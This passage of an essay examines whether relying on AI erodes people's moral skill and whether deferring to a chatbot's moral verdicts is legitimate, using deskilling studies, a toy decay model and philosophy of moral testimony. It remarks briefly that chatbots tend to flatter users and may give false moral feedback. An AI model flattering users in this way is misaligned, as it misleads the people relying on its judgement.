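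Beginners often learn judgement from routine work, which is also the easiest work to delegate. Rousse and Scapini (2026, *Journal of Expertise*) describe a new kind of expert who directs AI systems and checks the quality of work that the expert may be unable to do. They warn that AI so far seems to be eroding the entry-level jobs in which people used to learn the judgement required for such checking. In the town, a junior clerk who reads all 110 files learns what need looks like in different households. If an AI system reads them instead, the current head of the department may supervise it well, but the next head may lack the experience to do so.

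### Deskilling as a structural problem

Ferdman (2025) argues in *AI deskilling is a structural problem* that people would have to be "virtuous superheroes", a phrase from the philosopher Carl Mitcham, to keep their moral skill simply by choosing to use AI less. Most people develop the abilities that their surroundings invite them to use. For example, being in a library encourages people to read, and having a phone that answers every question encourages them to ask it. Ferdman calls an environment "capacity-hostile" if it offers few invitations to exercise human capacities and discourages people from looking for more.

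Ferdman distinguishes core capacities, such as knowing, creating, forming relationships, judging morally and exerting one's will, from ordinary skills. Societies have lost most of their skill at hunting and basket-weaving without much harm, since people used the time to learn other things. But Ferdman argues that a good human life consists partly in exercising the core capacities, so losing them makes a life worse even if machines supply everything they used to produce. This argument depends on perfectionism, a contested theory of well-being. Someone who thinks that a good life consists in happiness or satisfied desires could accept all of Ferdman's predictions and see no harm in them.

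People also learn skills from one another. A mentor passes on both a skill and a sense that it is worth having. If fewer people judge carefully, fewer beginners will learn to value careful judgement, which could lead to further decline.

Ferdman's main example is an AI assistant that plans its user's day, career and disputes with friends. A user who accepts the assistant's plan carries it out without having formed it, and can blame the assistant if the plan fails. Unlike a good human mentor, who eventually steps back, the assistant is always available. But Ferdman allows that an assistant does not damage users' capacities if they exercise them elsewhere, and accepts that machines such as the washing machine free people from drudgery. The worry is that, although each delegated task may be harmless, a person who delegates planning, writing, choosing and advising has fewer chances left to exercise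 those capacities. Finding out whether people do exercise them elsewhere requires evidence beyond the theory.

*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes a list of skills that people should not give up. The list includes the general capacity to make informed decisions over a lifetime, the skills that communities need for democratic decision-making, and skills that AI cannot simulate, which the abstract says include moral cognition. It gives four arguments, based on unhealthy dependence, the possibility of an electromagnetic pulse, the value of autonomy, and the right to an open future.

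The arguments for keeping moral skills differ in whom they apply to. An electromagnetic pulse could disable every machine at once, which is a reason for some people to keep the skills, but this does not show that everyone must. Autonomy is a reason for each person to keep them. The right to an open future usually means a child's right to grow up with options that adults have not closed off, so it applies mainly to people who have yet to acquire the skills.

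The claim that AI cannot simulate moral cognition is a weak reason for protecting people's moral cognition. Readers already find AI advice about as useful as Appiah's. Useful advice is not the same as moral cognition, but the case for keeping a skill should not depend on machines remaining bad at it. The case for keeping democratic skills is stronger, because citizens need them to govern themselves whatever machines can do.

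### A model of practice and decay

A small model shows how the mechanism could work. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *K* be a person's moral skill, on a scale where 1 is the level that someone maintains by handling every occasion unaided. Let *d* be the share of occasions that the person delegates. Then:

*K* next year = 0.95*K* + 0.05(1 − *d*)

In a simple model, people lose 5% of their skill each year and regain up to 0.05 through practice. Someone who starts at 1 and delegates nothing stays there, because the gain replaces the loss. If they instead delegate 80% of occasions, they regain only 0.01 a year. Their skill falls to 0.96 after one year and about 0.68 after ten, and tends towards 0.2, where gain and loss balance. Skill after *t* years is (1 − *d*) + (*K*₀ − (1 − *d*)) × 0.95<sup>*t*</sup>, where *K*₀ is the starting level and *d* is the share of occasions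 delegated.

| Person | Share delegated | After 10 years | After 20 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (starts at 1) | 20% | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Experienced (starts at 1) | 80% | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Beginner (starts at 0) | 0% | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Beginner (starts at 0) | 80% | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

After ten years of delegating on 80% of occasions, the experienced person and the beginner each have about 0.32 less skill than they would otherwise have had. That leaves the experienced person with two thirds of their skill, but the beginner with only a fifth of what they would have developed. In a town with both kinds of resident, the experienced ones could keep the problem from being noticed for a decade or more.

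These results depend on the model's assumptions, each of which could be wrong. If moral skill lasts as well as the ability to ride a bicycle, the 5% rate is far too high. With a rate of 1% for both loss and gain, the experienced person would still be at 0.92 after ten years. The model also assumes that every occasion adds equally to skill. If a fifth of the usual practice is enough to maintain moral skill, delegating 80% of occasions would not reduce it in someone who already has it.

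The model also assumes that people learn nothing from an occasion they delegate, but someone who follows the AI's reasoning and argues with it may learn something. If such an occasion gives half as much practice as an unaided one, the experienced person's skill is 0.84 after ten years and approaches 0.6 over time. If it gives more practice than an unaided one, delegation improves the skill. Experiments on other tasks have tested this assumption more than the model's other assumptions.

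### What people can do after the AI is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 Americans. In the first, participants worked on twelve fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". Then the assistant was removed without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers did not affect their pay.

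The people who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for those who had never had it. But the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to remove people who could not do basic fractions, and someone with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The remaining control group was therefore probably better at fractions to begin with, which would explain part of the gap.

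The second experiment corrected this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI became available. The two groups then lost similar shares of participants, and the gap shrank to six percentage points. A third experiment used reading comprehension tasks.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after having AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after having AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
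|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The difference in skipped problems in the second experiment could easily be due to chance. The other differences are statistically significant, so the AI did reduce what people did unaided, but the corrected fractions experiment suggests the effect is small.

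How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. However, people chose how to use the AI, so the low score of those who asked for answers may partly reflect who they were. The 37 people who reported not using the AI solved 89%, although they had worked unaided just like the control group. That gap must come from chance or from the kind of people who choose not to use an available AI. The groups had similar scores on three easy problems before the AI was available, but three easy problems are not enough to rule out differences in ability or motivation.

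It is also unclear whether the participants lost any skill, since people are unlikely to forget fractions in fifteen minutes. The control group had just practised on a dozen problems and those who copied answers had not, which would explain a gap even if no one's skill had declined. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that unaided work feels harder. If the same happens with moral questions, residents used to a chatbot's quick verdict may find a long public meeting harder to sit through. But the researchers tested people immediately after a single session, so they do not know whether the effect lasts or accumulates.

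Other studies cover longer periods and other skills. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave high school students GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. The students later did worse without it, though a version designed to guide them reduced the harm. Barcaui (2025) found lasting losses among undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework. In a small randomised trial, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that professional programmers who had AI help while learning a new programming library did worse on a quiz afterwards, and how much worse depended on how they had used the AI. All three studies concern people learning something new, so they are evidence about failing to acquire a skill.

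The best-known evidence for the loss of an established skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared how often doctors working without AI found precancerous growths before and after their clinics introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, as Communications of the ACM reports. A fall of about a fifth among practising doctors is worrying, and it resembles what the model predicts for experienced people, though it happened faster. But the study was observational, so AI may not have caused the whole fall if the patients or the doctors' workload also changed between the two periods.

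Better evidence is hard to get from ordinary records. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a pilot analysis of students who scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams, where they could not. The gap could reflect dependence on AI, but the analysis could not separate AI's effect from those of format, timing and stakes, which also differ between assignments and exams.

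### AI tutors

If people learn less because the AI gives them answers, an AI that makes them work out the answers themselves might do no harm or even help. The guiding version of GPT-4 that Bastani and colleagues tested only reduced the harm, but two other trials of AI designed for teaching had better results.

The larger trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), included 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics, over three semesters. The researchers helped instructors design AI tools for their own classes, and randomly assigned each class to start using them immediately or a term later. The tools included coaches that asked questions, practice tutors, and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers measured learning only through exams on which students could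 not use AI, usually on paper and under supervision.

Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when the researchers analysed individual students, and by 0.26 when they analysed whole classes. The confidence interval for classes runs from 0.02 to 0.51, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Students in the delayed classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots on their own. If they did, the trial compared designed tools with unguided use rather than with no AI.

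*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi, 2025) reports a smaller British trial that assigned 165 secondary school students to chat about mathematics with either a human tutor or an AI whose every message a human tutor had checked. Students who had the supervised AI later solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those who had human tutors. This shows that a supervised AI can match human tutors, but the trial did not test an unsupervised one.

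Li and colleagues attribute their result to instructors' knowledge of their students. It may equally come from what the tools required students to do, since most of the instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. The trial was too small to show which designs worked. The contrast with the harm that Bastani and colleagues found would be easier to explain if the effect of AI depends on how much of the work it leaves to the learner. In the model, a delegated occasion could then give either more or less practice than an unaided one, depending on the tool. This is why some researchers are trying to design moral advisers that improve their users' moral skill.

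Some of the instructors also noticed that students turned to people less. One said that fewer students emailed about practical matters or came to office hours. The exams would not have measured this change, but it might be a loss if people learn moral skill partly from one another, as Ferdman and Wong both hold.

### How far this applies to moral skill

None of these studies measured moral judgement, and little other research has done so. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, catalogued 584 empirical papers from searches that ended in August 2025. Only 21 concerned AI, and those relied heavily on self-reports and concentrated on abilities such as critical thinking and creativity. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences up to 2025 and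 found none on deskilling of any kind. Neither review looked specifically for moral reasoning or covered the 2026 experiments. But the claim that AI weakens moral skill currently rests on an imperfect analogy with other skills.

When participants in the experiments by Liu and colleagues got a fraction problem wrong, the correct solution appeared on the screen. Moral questions have no answer key, so a resident who misjudges a neighbour's claim finds out, if at all, from the neighbour's anger or from their own later regret. Because such feedback comes mostly from other people, a person who consults only a chatbot may miss it, and a flattering chatbot may give false feedback.

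Poor feedback also weakens the case for practice. Someone can repeat the same prejudice for forty years and only become more confident in it. In the model, every unaided judgment improves skill, but bad judgments may teach people nothing or the wrong thing. Advice that made people reconsider might then improve their skill more than judging alone again.

The lack of an answer key also makes the skill hard to test. But researchers could measure parts of it without deciding who is right. They could ask people to list what matters in a new case, or to explain their view to someone who disagrees. They could also describe the same conflict in different ways and see whether people's verdicts change, as researchers have done with language models.

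Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, would expect such tests to miss a good deal. They think a person of good judgement sees what a situation calls for without applying rules, and that nobody can write this ability down. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss the reasons not to shoot. They add that AI systems cannot have such judgement, because if programmers could codify it, they would probably have built it in. But language models learn from examples, and can do many things that nobody has written rules for. If judgement cannot be written down as rules, it may be hard to teach and test, but AI systems might still have it.

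People also practice moral skills far more often than they practice fractions or colonoscopy. They share housework, break bad news, and decide whether to report a colleague or forgive a brother. Even those who ask a chatbot about difficult situations with others still have to handle most such situations unaided. In the model, the skill of someone who delegates 5% of their moral decisions never falls below 0.95. A large decline from this cause is therefore unlikely for most people today.

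People practise some kinds of moral judgement much less often than others. Few residents ever have to divide scarce care among strangers, and a public meeting may be the only place where they do it together. If the council delegated these decisions to an AI system, it could remove every such occasion at once. Daily life would then maintain the skill only if what people learn at home carries over to public decisions.

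Moral skill, unlike arithmetic, also involves emotion. A person of good moral judgement is moved by what they see, and Ferdman argues that we learn to notice another person as a moral being partly through that person's voice and gaze. A clerk who visits a frail applicant may learn something they would not learn from reading the same facts on a screen. Moral skill could therefore be more vulnerable than arithmetic, since AI advice usually arrives as text. It could also be more durable, if emotional dispositions formed in childhood last without much practice. The experiments on fractions, coding and colonoscopy cannot show which is true.

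### What people do with the time they save

Delegation also frees time that people may use to build other moral skills, a possibility Vallor takes seriously. Robots that lifted patients and did other exhausting work could give nurses and relatives more time to talk with patients, and Vallor thinks people learn to care through such conversations. In war, AI could point out morally relevant features of a battlefield or show soldiers how far their habits depart from the standards they accept. In the town, an AI system that summarised the applications might save residents hours of paperwork, which they could spend considering the reasons for different rankings.

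Technology may also change which skills people need. Curzer (2018), in *Yesterday's virtue ethicists meet tomorrow's high tech*, responds to Vallor's 2016 book *Technology and the Virtues*, which describes a dozen virtues that technology makes especially important and seven threats to them. Curzer proposes eight ways in which those virtues must change. Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that new weapons have changed what soldiers must do to be virtuous without making virtue obsolete, and cite the moral conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine. But a drone pilot still decides whom to attack, so the example shows that moral skill can survive a change of tools but is little evidence of what happens when the tool makes the decision.

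*Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, an article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, accepts that the underlying concern is important but questions whether "deskilling" is the right concept. The term comes from studies of factory work, where a machinist's skill was fairly easy to define. If moral skill changes form as technology changes, a test of the old form could record a loss when people had only adapted.

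People also disagree about which moral work is safe to delegate. Wood and Rebera suggest treating practical judgement as a finite resource. On that view, councillors who let a system handle routine applications would have more attention left for the hard ones. Ferdman draws the opposite lesson from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which Lisanne Bainbridge observed that operators stay skilled by frequently using what they know. If a machine handles the routine cases, people face the exceptions without having practised. Both could be right, because delegating the easy cases might improve this year's decisions but weaken those the council makes ten years later.

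Freed time helps only if people use it to practise the skill in question. Residents might not spend the hours saved on meetings on any moral practice, or they might practise a different skill. A resident who visits an elderly neighbour every week learns patience and attention, but does not practise explaining to another family why it must wait.

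## Why relying on others' moral conclusions is disputed

Any decline in moral skill would take years, but many philosophers think something is already missing the first time a competent adult adopts a moral conclusion on someone else's word, even if the conclusion is right. Fileva (2022) begins *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* by contrasting two cases. There is nothing wrong with simply believing a reliable friend who says that it is raining, but if the same friend says that a war is unjust, it seems better to think the matter through for oneself.

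The contrast is puzzling because a person could learn something true by trusting the friend in either case. Philosophers call what people tell one another "testimony". Pessimists about moral testimony think something is wrong with taking moral conclusions on trust, and optimists disagree. Most of them had friends, priests and teachers in mind, but Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined a phone app that answers moral questions. He found that something seemed wrong with relying on it even if users knew it was reliable. If so, making chatbots more reliable would not remove the problem.

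### What the voter relies on

Suppose a country is about to hold a referendum on whether doctors may help terminally ill adults end their lives. Nora, a voter with no settled view, asks a chatbot whether the law should allow it. The chatbot answers that it should, and she believes it.

Suppose Nora adopts a chatbot's view on whether the law should allow assisted dying. She may be relying on the chatbot only for facts. Perhaps she already thought the law should allow assisted dying if hardly anyone would be pressured into it, and she trusts the chatbot to know what has happened in other countries. Philosophers call this impure or empirical deference, and few object to it. In pure deference, Nora already has the facts and takes the chatbot's word for how to weigh a dying person's wishes against the risk to others.

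Howell further divides pure deference into derivative and foundational kinds. In derivative deference, the verdict rests on values the person already holds. Someone who asks a priest whether to tell their parents a kind lie, for example, may already value both honesty and respect for parents, and want help weighing them. In foundational deference, the person takes on a value they did not hold before. Howell finds foundational deference the most troubling, and derivative deference more troubling when people don't know what the verdict is based on. The artificial moral advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu proposed would encourage derivative deference, since it works from the user's values. Nora cannot tell which kind hers is, because a bare "yes" does not show whose values it is based on.

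A bare verdict can also convey facts. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, imagines two people who agree that eating fish is wrong if fish feel pain. If one of them, an expert on animal pain, says that eating fish is wrong, the other can infer that fish feel pain and reach the moral conclusion alone. Nora could do the same with a doctor whose values she shares, but hardly with a chatbot whose values she does not know. The same one-word answer is therefore more likely to lead to pure deference when it comes from a chatbot.

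### What pessimists think is missing

The leading explanation is that Nora lacks moral understanding. She may know that the law should allow assisted dying, but she does not grasp why. Philip Nickel, Robert Hopkins and Alison Hills have defended different forms of this explanation. In Hopkins's version, people have a right to a moral belief only if they are aware of the reasons that make it true.

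Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, analyses understanding as a set of six abilities. Someone who understands why a moral claim is true can:

- follow another person's explanation of it
- explain it in their own words
- reach the conclusion from the reasons
- reach the right conclusion in a similar case from similar reasons
- give the right reasons when told the conclusion
- give the right reasons when told the conclusion in a similar case

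If someone asks Nora whether the law should also cover a patient with early dementia who wants to fix a date for a later death, her "yes" does not help her answer. According to Hills, she cannacquire the abilities she needs to answer such questions only through practice, as with swimming, and not by being told things.

Hills also thinks that understanding affects whether Nora's vote has moral worth. Kant contrasted two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. Only the first one's action has moral worth, which requires doing the right thing for the right reasons. On Hills's view, if Nora votes yes because a chatbot told her to, she may vote rightly, but her vote has no moral worth. Howell replies that this confuses how Nora learned something with why she acts on it. If she has come to know through the chatbot that the current ban is wrong, she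 can still vote against it because it is wrong.

Howell also tests the understanding account with two invented characters. Urkel has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he takes his basic values from the app. He can then explain and justify verdicts as well as anyone, but he still seems to lack something. Ursula reliably does the right thing and feels the right way about it, but she cannot explain her reasons and leaves that to others. She still seems admirable. If both reactions are right, understanding is not enough for what pessimists care about, and it is not always necessary either.

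Howell argues that Ursula has a virtuous character and Urkel does not. A generous person gives reliably, enjoys giving, and notices when someone is in need, and these dispositions support one another. Taking a belief from an app does not involve such dispositions, so Nora might believe in a right to assisted dying yet feel nothing when she hears a patient plead for it. Roger Crisp similarly argues that a person with practical wisdom grasps both moral principles and how they apply, which nobody achieves by deferring. Hills objects that an intuition can be just as isolated from the rest of someone's character, and that trusting a good adviser could be a first step towards an integrated view. Howell's account is best read as a judgement about Nora's character rather than her act of deferring, since Howell allows that people who need to defer often should.

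Fletcher thinks the understanding account misses how strange moral deference sounds. "The stadium is on 21st Street. Ruth told me" is an ordinary remark, but "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me" sounds like a joke, and so does calling a painting beautiful because Ruth said it was. Fletcher explains this by pointing to feelings such as guilt, anger and resentment, which respond to what someone has done and are hard to produce on request. Nora can believe at once that a law is unjust, but she can't resent it until she sees what is unjust about it. This may be why a moral opinion based only on deference seems half-hearted.

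Fletcher also says pure moral deference is extremely rare. Landes and colleagues found that a bare recommendation can shift people's ratings, which raises some doubt about that claim, though people can move a rating slider without feeling anything.

Julia Driver's explanation is that deference conflicts with autonomy. Howell struggles to identify which of Nora's acts is not autonomous, since she freely chose to ask the chatbot and can still vote either way. If somebody had set it up to mislead her, they would deserve most of the blame for her vote, but Howell does not think this shows that she lacked autonomy. People depend on outside sources for almost everything they believe, so nobody would be autonomous if dependence alone destroyed autonomy.

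### The case for deferring

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) points out that people often take moral advice. An engaged couple ask a friend whether it is fair to request more money from the richer set of parents. A schoolgirl asks whether her friends' pranks on a new classmate amount to bullying. They have good reasons to ask, because their own interests may bias them and some people are better at recognising unfairness or bullying, much as experienced doctors are better at reading X-rays. Sliwa denies that they must think the question through again after getting advice. If the couple distrust their own judgement, more thinking may only help them talk themselves into the answer they wanted.

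Sliwa attributes the unease in other cases to something other than testimony. A man who phones a friend to ask whether saving a drowning child is worth ruining his suit is alarming because he needs to ask, but once he has asked, he is right to believe the answer. Other people defer so that they can blame somebody else if things go wrong. Some questions are so controversial that no single adviser is reliable. If distinguished experts disagree about whether a painting is a real Monet, its owner cannot settle the matter by picking one of them.

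Assisted dying is controversial in this sense, so Sliwa's defence of moral testimony does not cover Nora's belief. Thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about it, and another adviser, or even the same chatbot if she had worded her question differently, might have convinced her of the opposite. The defence applies better to questions about how an accepted principle fits a particular case, such as whether a relative's remarks to a dying patient amount to pressure.

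David Enoch goes further than Sliwa. He argues in *Moral Deference* that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so they are sometimes morally required to defer to someone more likely to be right. Refusing would put other people's interests at risk for the sake of thinking for oneself. This argument is strong for a doctor who must decide today whether to honour a patient's request. It is weaker for Nora, who has weeks to think and whose single vote will almost certainly not change the result.

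Linda Zagzebski defends deferring to moral exemplars. A chatbot is a poor candidate for an exemplar because users can know it only through its answers, and it has no life or conduct of its own by which they could judge its character.

Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, agrees with pessimists that deference falls short of an ideal but denies that it is objectionable. In the main example, a man with a tiny flat has a poor cousin who needs a place to stay. The man does not know whether generosity requires paying for a hotel, so he asks Gina, a friend known for her generosity, and accepts her answer that it does not. Sreenivasan argues that if the man could not have understood the reasons, he loses no understanding by trusting her, because guessing or doing nothing would not have helped him understand either. If he could and should have worked out the answer himself, his fault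 lies in not trying, and he would have been equally at fault if he had guessed.

This does not excuse Nora, because she can come to understand the answer. She can ask the chatbot to explain it, ask again if she does not follow, and then ask for the best case on the other side. Chatbots make it easier to defer, but they also make it easier to learn the reasons for an answer, so "I could not have understood it" will seldom be a good excuse for their users.

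Knutzen takes a position between the two camps in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, arguing that how people sustain a moral belief matters more than how they acquire it. A student who accepts a professor's moral conclusion in class and later thinks it through has done nothing troubling. It is disappointing if the student still believes it years later only because the professor said so, though it would not be if the belief were about arctic foxes. Knutzen adds that moral reflection has opportunity costs of its own, because people could sometimes spend the time on more important moral goals. If Nora spends the weeks before the referendum nursing her father, she may have a good reason to rely on the chatbot for now.

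### Fileva's collective moral governance

Fileva defends a moderate pessimism with two parts. Presumption is the claim that moral deference is "guilty until proven innocent", meaning that it needs a reason in its favour. Someone who is drunk or facing a high-stakes decision may have such a reason. Asymmetry is the claim that no similar presumption applies to ordinary non-moral questions. A diner who can't be bothered to work out the tip may let a friend do it, but laziness is not a good enough reason to let the friend decide whether a war is just. Because the thesis allows exceptions, the optimists' examples of sensible deference do not refute it.

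Daniel Groll and Jason Decker, like Sliwa, deny the asymmetry. They say that in any field, including arithmetic, needing to be told something obvious reveals a defect, while relying on others for less obvious truths is fine. Fileva answers that moral deference seems wrong on hard questions too. Nora's uncertainty about assisted dying shows no defect in her, but people still expect her to try to answer the question herself.

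Fileva then argues that none of the four main explanations accounts for this expectation. The argument against each relies on the fact that people readily accept moral judgements with the same supposed flaw, provided that the judgements are the person's own:

| Explanation | What Nora's belief lacks | Fileva's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | A grasp of the reasons | People judge versions of the trolley problem differently without being able to say why |
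| Affect | A fitting emotional response | People can judge a distant calamity to be terrible without feeling distress |
| Virtue | The wisdom of an exemplary person | Someone who relies on a gut feeling, or on cold reasoning, also falls short of the ideal |
| Autonomy | Direct use of her own judgement | Trusting an intuition one cannot explain is also a kind of deference |

Fileva concludes that the problem is Nora's reliance on someone else's understanding or feeling, not her own lack of it. The counterexamples show that no single explanation is complete. They are less effective against a pessimist who is also suspicious of unexplained intuitions, as Peter Singer and Joshua Greene are. Fileva replies that most people do not share this suspicion, which is enough for an account of why most people find deference odd.

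Fileva's own explanation starts from how a community divides moral work. People leave physics to physicists because they think this gives everyone the best chance of learning the truth. But Fileva says that, at least in the West, people assume every adult without a serious cognitive impairment can make moral judgements and has a duty to do so, as citizens have a duty to take part in politics. Fileva calls this shared enterprise collective moral governance. It draws on everyone's "moral compass", which includes intuitions as well as arguments. A person who says "I can't fault your reasoning, but the conclusion seems wrong" has contributed some evidence. Dissenters contribute more, because they usually lose something by speaking out.

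People have to keep these moral compasses in working order, so they discourage one another from outsourcing moral reasoning. Outside special circumstances, "the war is just because Beth told me so" is not an acceptable answer. This explains Presumption, and the contrast with physics explains Asymmetry. The duty goes beyond not deferring. In Shakespeare's *Henry V*, two soldiers obey the king but decline to judge whether his war is just. They have not adopted anyone's moral opinion, but Fileva thinks they still have not fully done their part.

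Fileva accepts that some communities defer to moral authorities. Some religious believers look to a holy book or the Pope, and the philosopher John Kekes defends moral authorities in secular life. Fileva gives two brief replies. First, pressing adults to defer may be incompatible with their dignity. The butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day* realises this when he reflects that he cannot even claim to have made his own mistakes. Second, a society that consults everyone has a better chance of finding the moral truth, because an authority may turn out to be selfish, and even a wise one cannot take in every perspective.

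### When millions consult one system

Fileva's claim about finding the truth depends more than the rest of the argument on how many people defer to the same source. To see why, suppose 101 people vote on a moral question that has a right answer. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A chatbot is right 90% of the time, and some voters copy its answer.

| Voters who copy the chatbot | Chance that the majority is right |
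|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 30 | 90% |
| All 101 | 90% |

In a group of 101 voters, each one who copies the chatbot becomes more likely to be right, and the first ten to do so don't make the majority less reliable. But once thirty copy it, the majority is hardly more reliable than the chatbot, because the other 71 can seldom outvote them when the chatbot is wrong. This fits Fileva's view that deference can be the best policy for one person on one occasion and still be a bad general practice.

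But these numbers are invented, and different ones can reverse the result. If each voter were right only 52% of the time, a majority of independent voters would be right about 66% of the time, and the group would be right more often if it copied the chatbot. Real voters also share newspapers, churches and prejudices, so their mistakes are not independent. Fileva's argument from accuracy therefore requires people to be reasonably good judges who make different mistakes. The argument from dignity does not require this, but it concerns social pressure to defer, and nobody has pressured Nora to ask a chatbot.

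Chatbots learn from people who wrote things down, mostly about past cases, and developers' training choices affect how much each view counts. These limits weaken the argument, which a defender of AI advice might make, that a chatbot has already consulted everyone's moral views because it learned from the writing of millions of people. Appiah's remark about a "cultural average" suggests a similar idea. If Nora and millions of others stop forming their own views on new questions, later systems will also have fewer independent views to learn from.

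Deference to a chatbot is also harder for other people to notice. The practice Fileva describes works because "Beth told me so" sounds like a poor answer. But Nora can ask the chatbot for three good arguments and repeat them to her neighbours as her own, and they will have no reason to object.

### Whether a machine can vouch for an answer

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the unease about moral deference as unease about deferring to an equal. On that view, an AI system that was clearly better than people at moral questions might remove the problem, but it would be difficult to show that it was better. Howell suggests that people can test an adviser on questions they can judge for themselves and then trust it on other questions. But a chatbot that agrees with nearly everyone about cruelty may still be a poor guide to assisted dying, where people disagree about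 what a correct answer would be.

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) argues that even a reliable machine does not tell anyone anything. It relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that people who assert something commit themselves to defending it, accepting what follows from it and acting accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire and then carries on as usual has not really claimed that it is. Most philosophers agree that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do. If so, the paper concludes, machines cannot be responsible for what they "say" either, and so cannot make assertions. Their outputs justify a belief only if one or more people take responsibility for them.

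Sparrow and Flenady compare AI systems to a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" at red things. A listener who knows how reliable the parrot is can infer that something red is nearby, as they would from a gauge, but the parrot has not made a claim. People rarely notice this "testimony gap" because somebody has usually vouched for a machine before they use it. The person who vouches remains responsible for the output and cannot pass that responsibility to the machine. Communities can settle who is qualified to vouch for which machines, but they may later find that they trusted a machine irresponsibly. Sparrow and Flenady therefore think that people can only work around the gap, not close it.

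It is hard to see who could vouch for the chatbot's answer to Nora about assisted dying. The maker of a medical scanner can compare the scanner's readings with what surgeons later find, but no similar check exists for a moral verdict. A company could vouch that its chatbot reports facts carefully. If it also vouched for the verdict, Nora would be deferring to the company, which again raises the question of whether she should rely on someone else's moral conclusion.

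The argument depends on Brandom's theory of assertion, which many philosophers reject. Someone who thinks testimony is just a reliable source of information will say that a machine without understanding is good enough if it is sufficiently accurate. Sparrow and Flenady themselves allow people to draw inferences from a machine's track record, so an infallible app would still give its users evidence, but no one to hold to account. This matters more when Nora repeats the app's verdict at a public meeting than when she consults it alone, because she is then vouching for it and her neighbours can fairly ask her for reasons.

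### How much weight to give the answer

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems could be authorities but disputes that users should defer to them completely. Zagzebski's "preemptionism" holds that people should let a recognised authority's judgement replace their own reasons, because if the authority is right more often than they are, mixing in their own opinion only lowers accuracy. Lange objects that the authority may have overlooked something the user knows. Such oversights are harder to notice with AI systems, because these systems do not hesitate or show doubt as people do. Users who defer to an opaque system also lose their own reasons without gaining others. Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, in which users weigh the AI's answer alongside their other reasons.

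In practice, users would defer to a proven system unless one of four conditions held. Lange's examples come from fields such as medicine and finance, but if the rule is extended to morality, all four could apply to Nora:

- The question lies outside the area in which anyone has validated the system. Nobody has validated a chatbot on assisted dying.
- The system shows bias or repeated errors. Chatbots tend to flatter their users, and their verdicts can depend on wording.
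- A comparably reliable authority disagrees. Nora could easily find one.
- The user has a reason that the system may not have considered. Nora may have seen a relative die slowly, or felt pressure to agree to something while she was ill.

Lange expects few current systems to meet the standard even in technical fields, so on this view Nora should not defer.

If a system did meet the standard, the total evidence view would often lead users to the same conclusion as preemptionism. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time and Nora 60%, and their errors are independent, the chatbot is right in about six out of seven disagreements. Nora should therefore side with it even if she counts her own opinion as evidence, unless she knows something that its answer left out. Lange argues that looking for such exceptions would keep users from losing their expertise. But if exceptions are rare, users will get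 little practice in spotting them, which is Vallor's worry about human supervisors.

### Advice with reasons the user can check

Nora's position changes if the chatbot gives her an argument. It might say that patients may already refuse treatment that would keep them alive, that asking for help to die is a similar choice, and that safeguards elsewhere have kept pressure on patients rare. Nora can check the claim about safeguards against official reports that some agency is answerable for, so the testimony gap does not arise there. She can test the comparison by asking whether withdrawing a ventilator is the same kind of act as supplying a lethal drug. But to judge a claim about how much weight a patient's choice deserves, she can only consider how plausible she finds it, what else she would have to accept if she agreed, and what people who reject it say.

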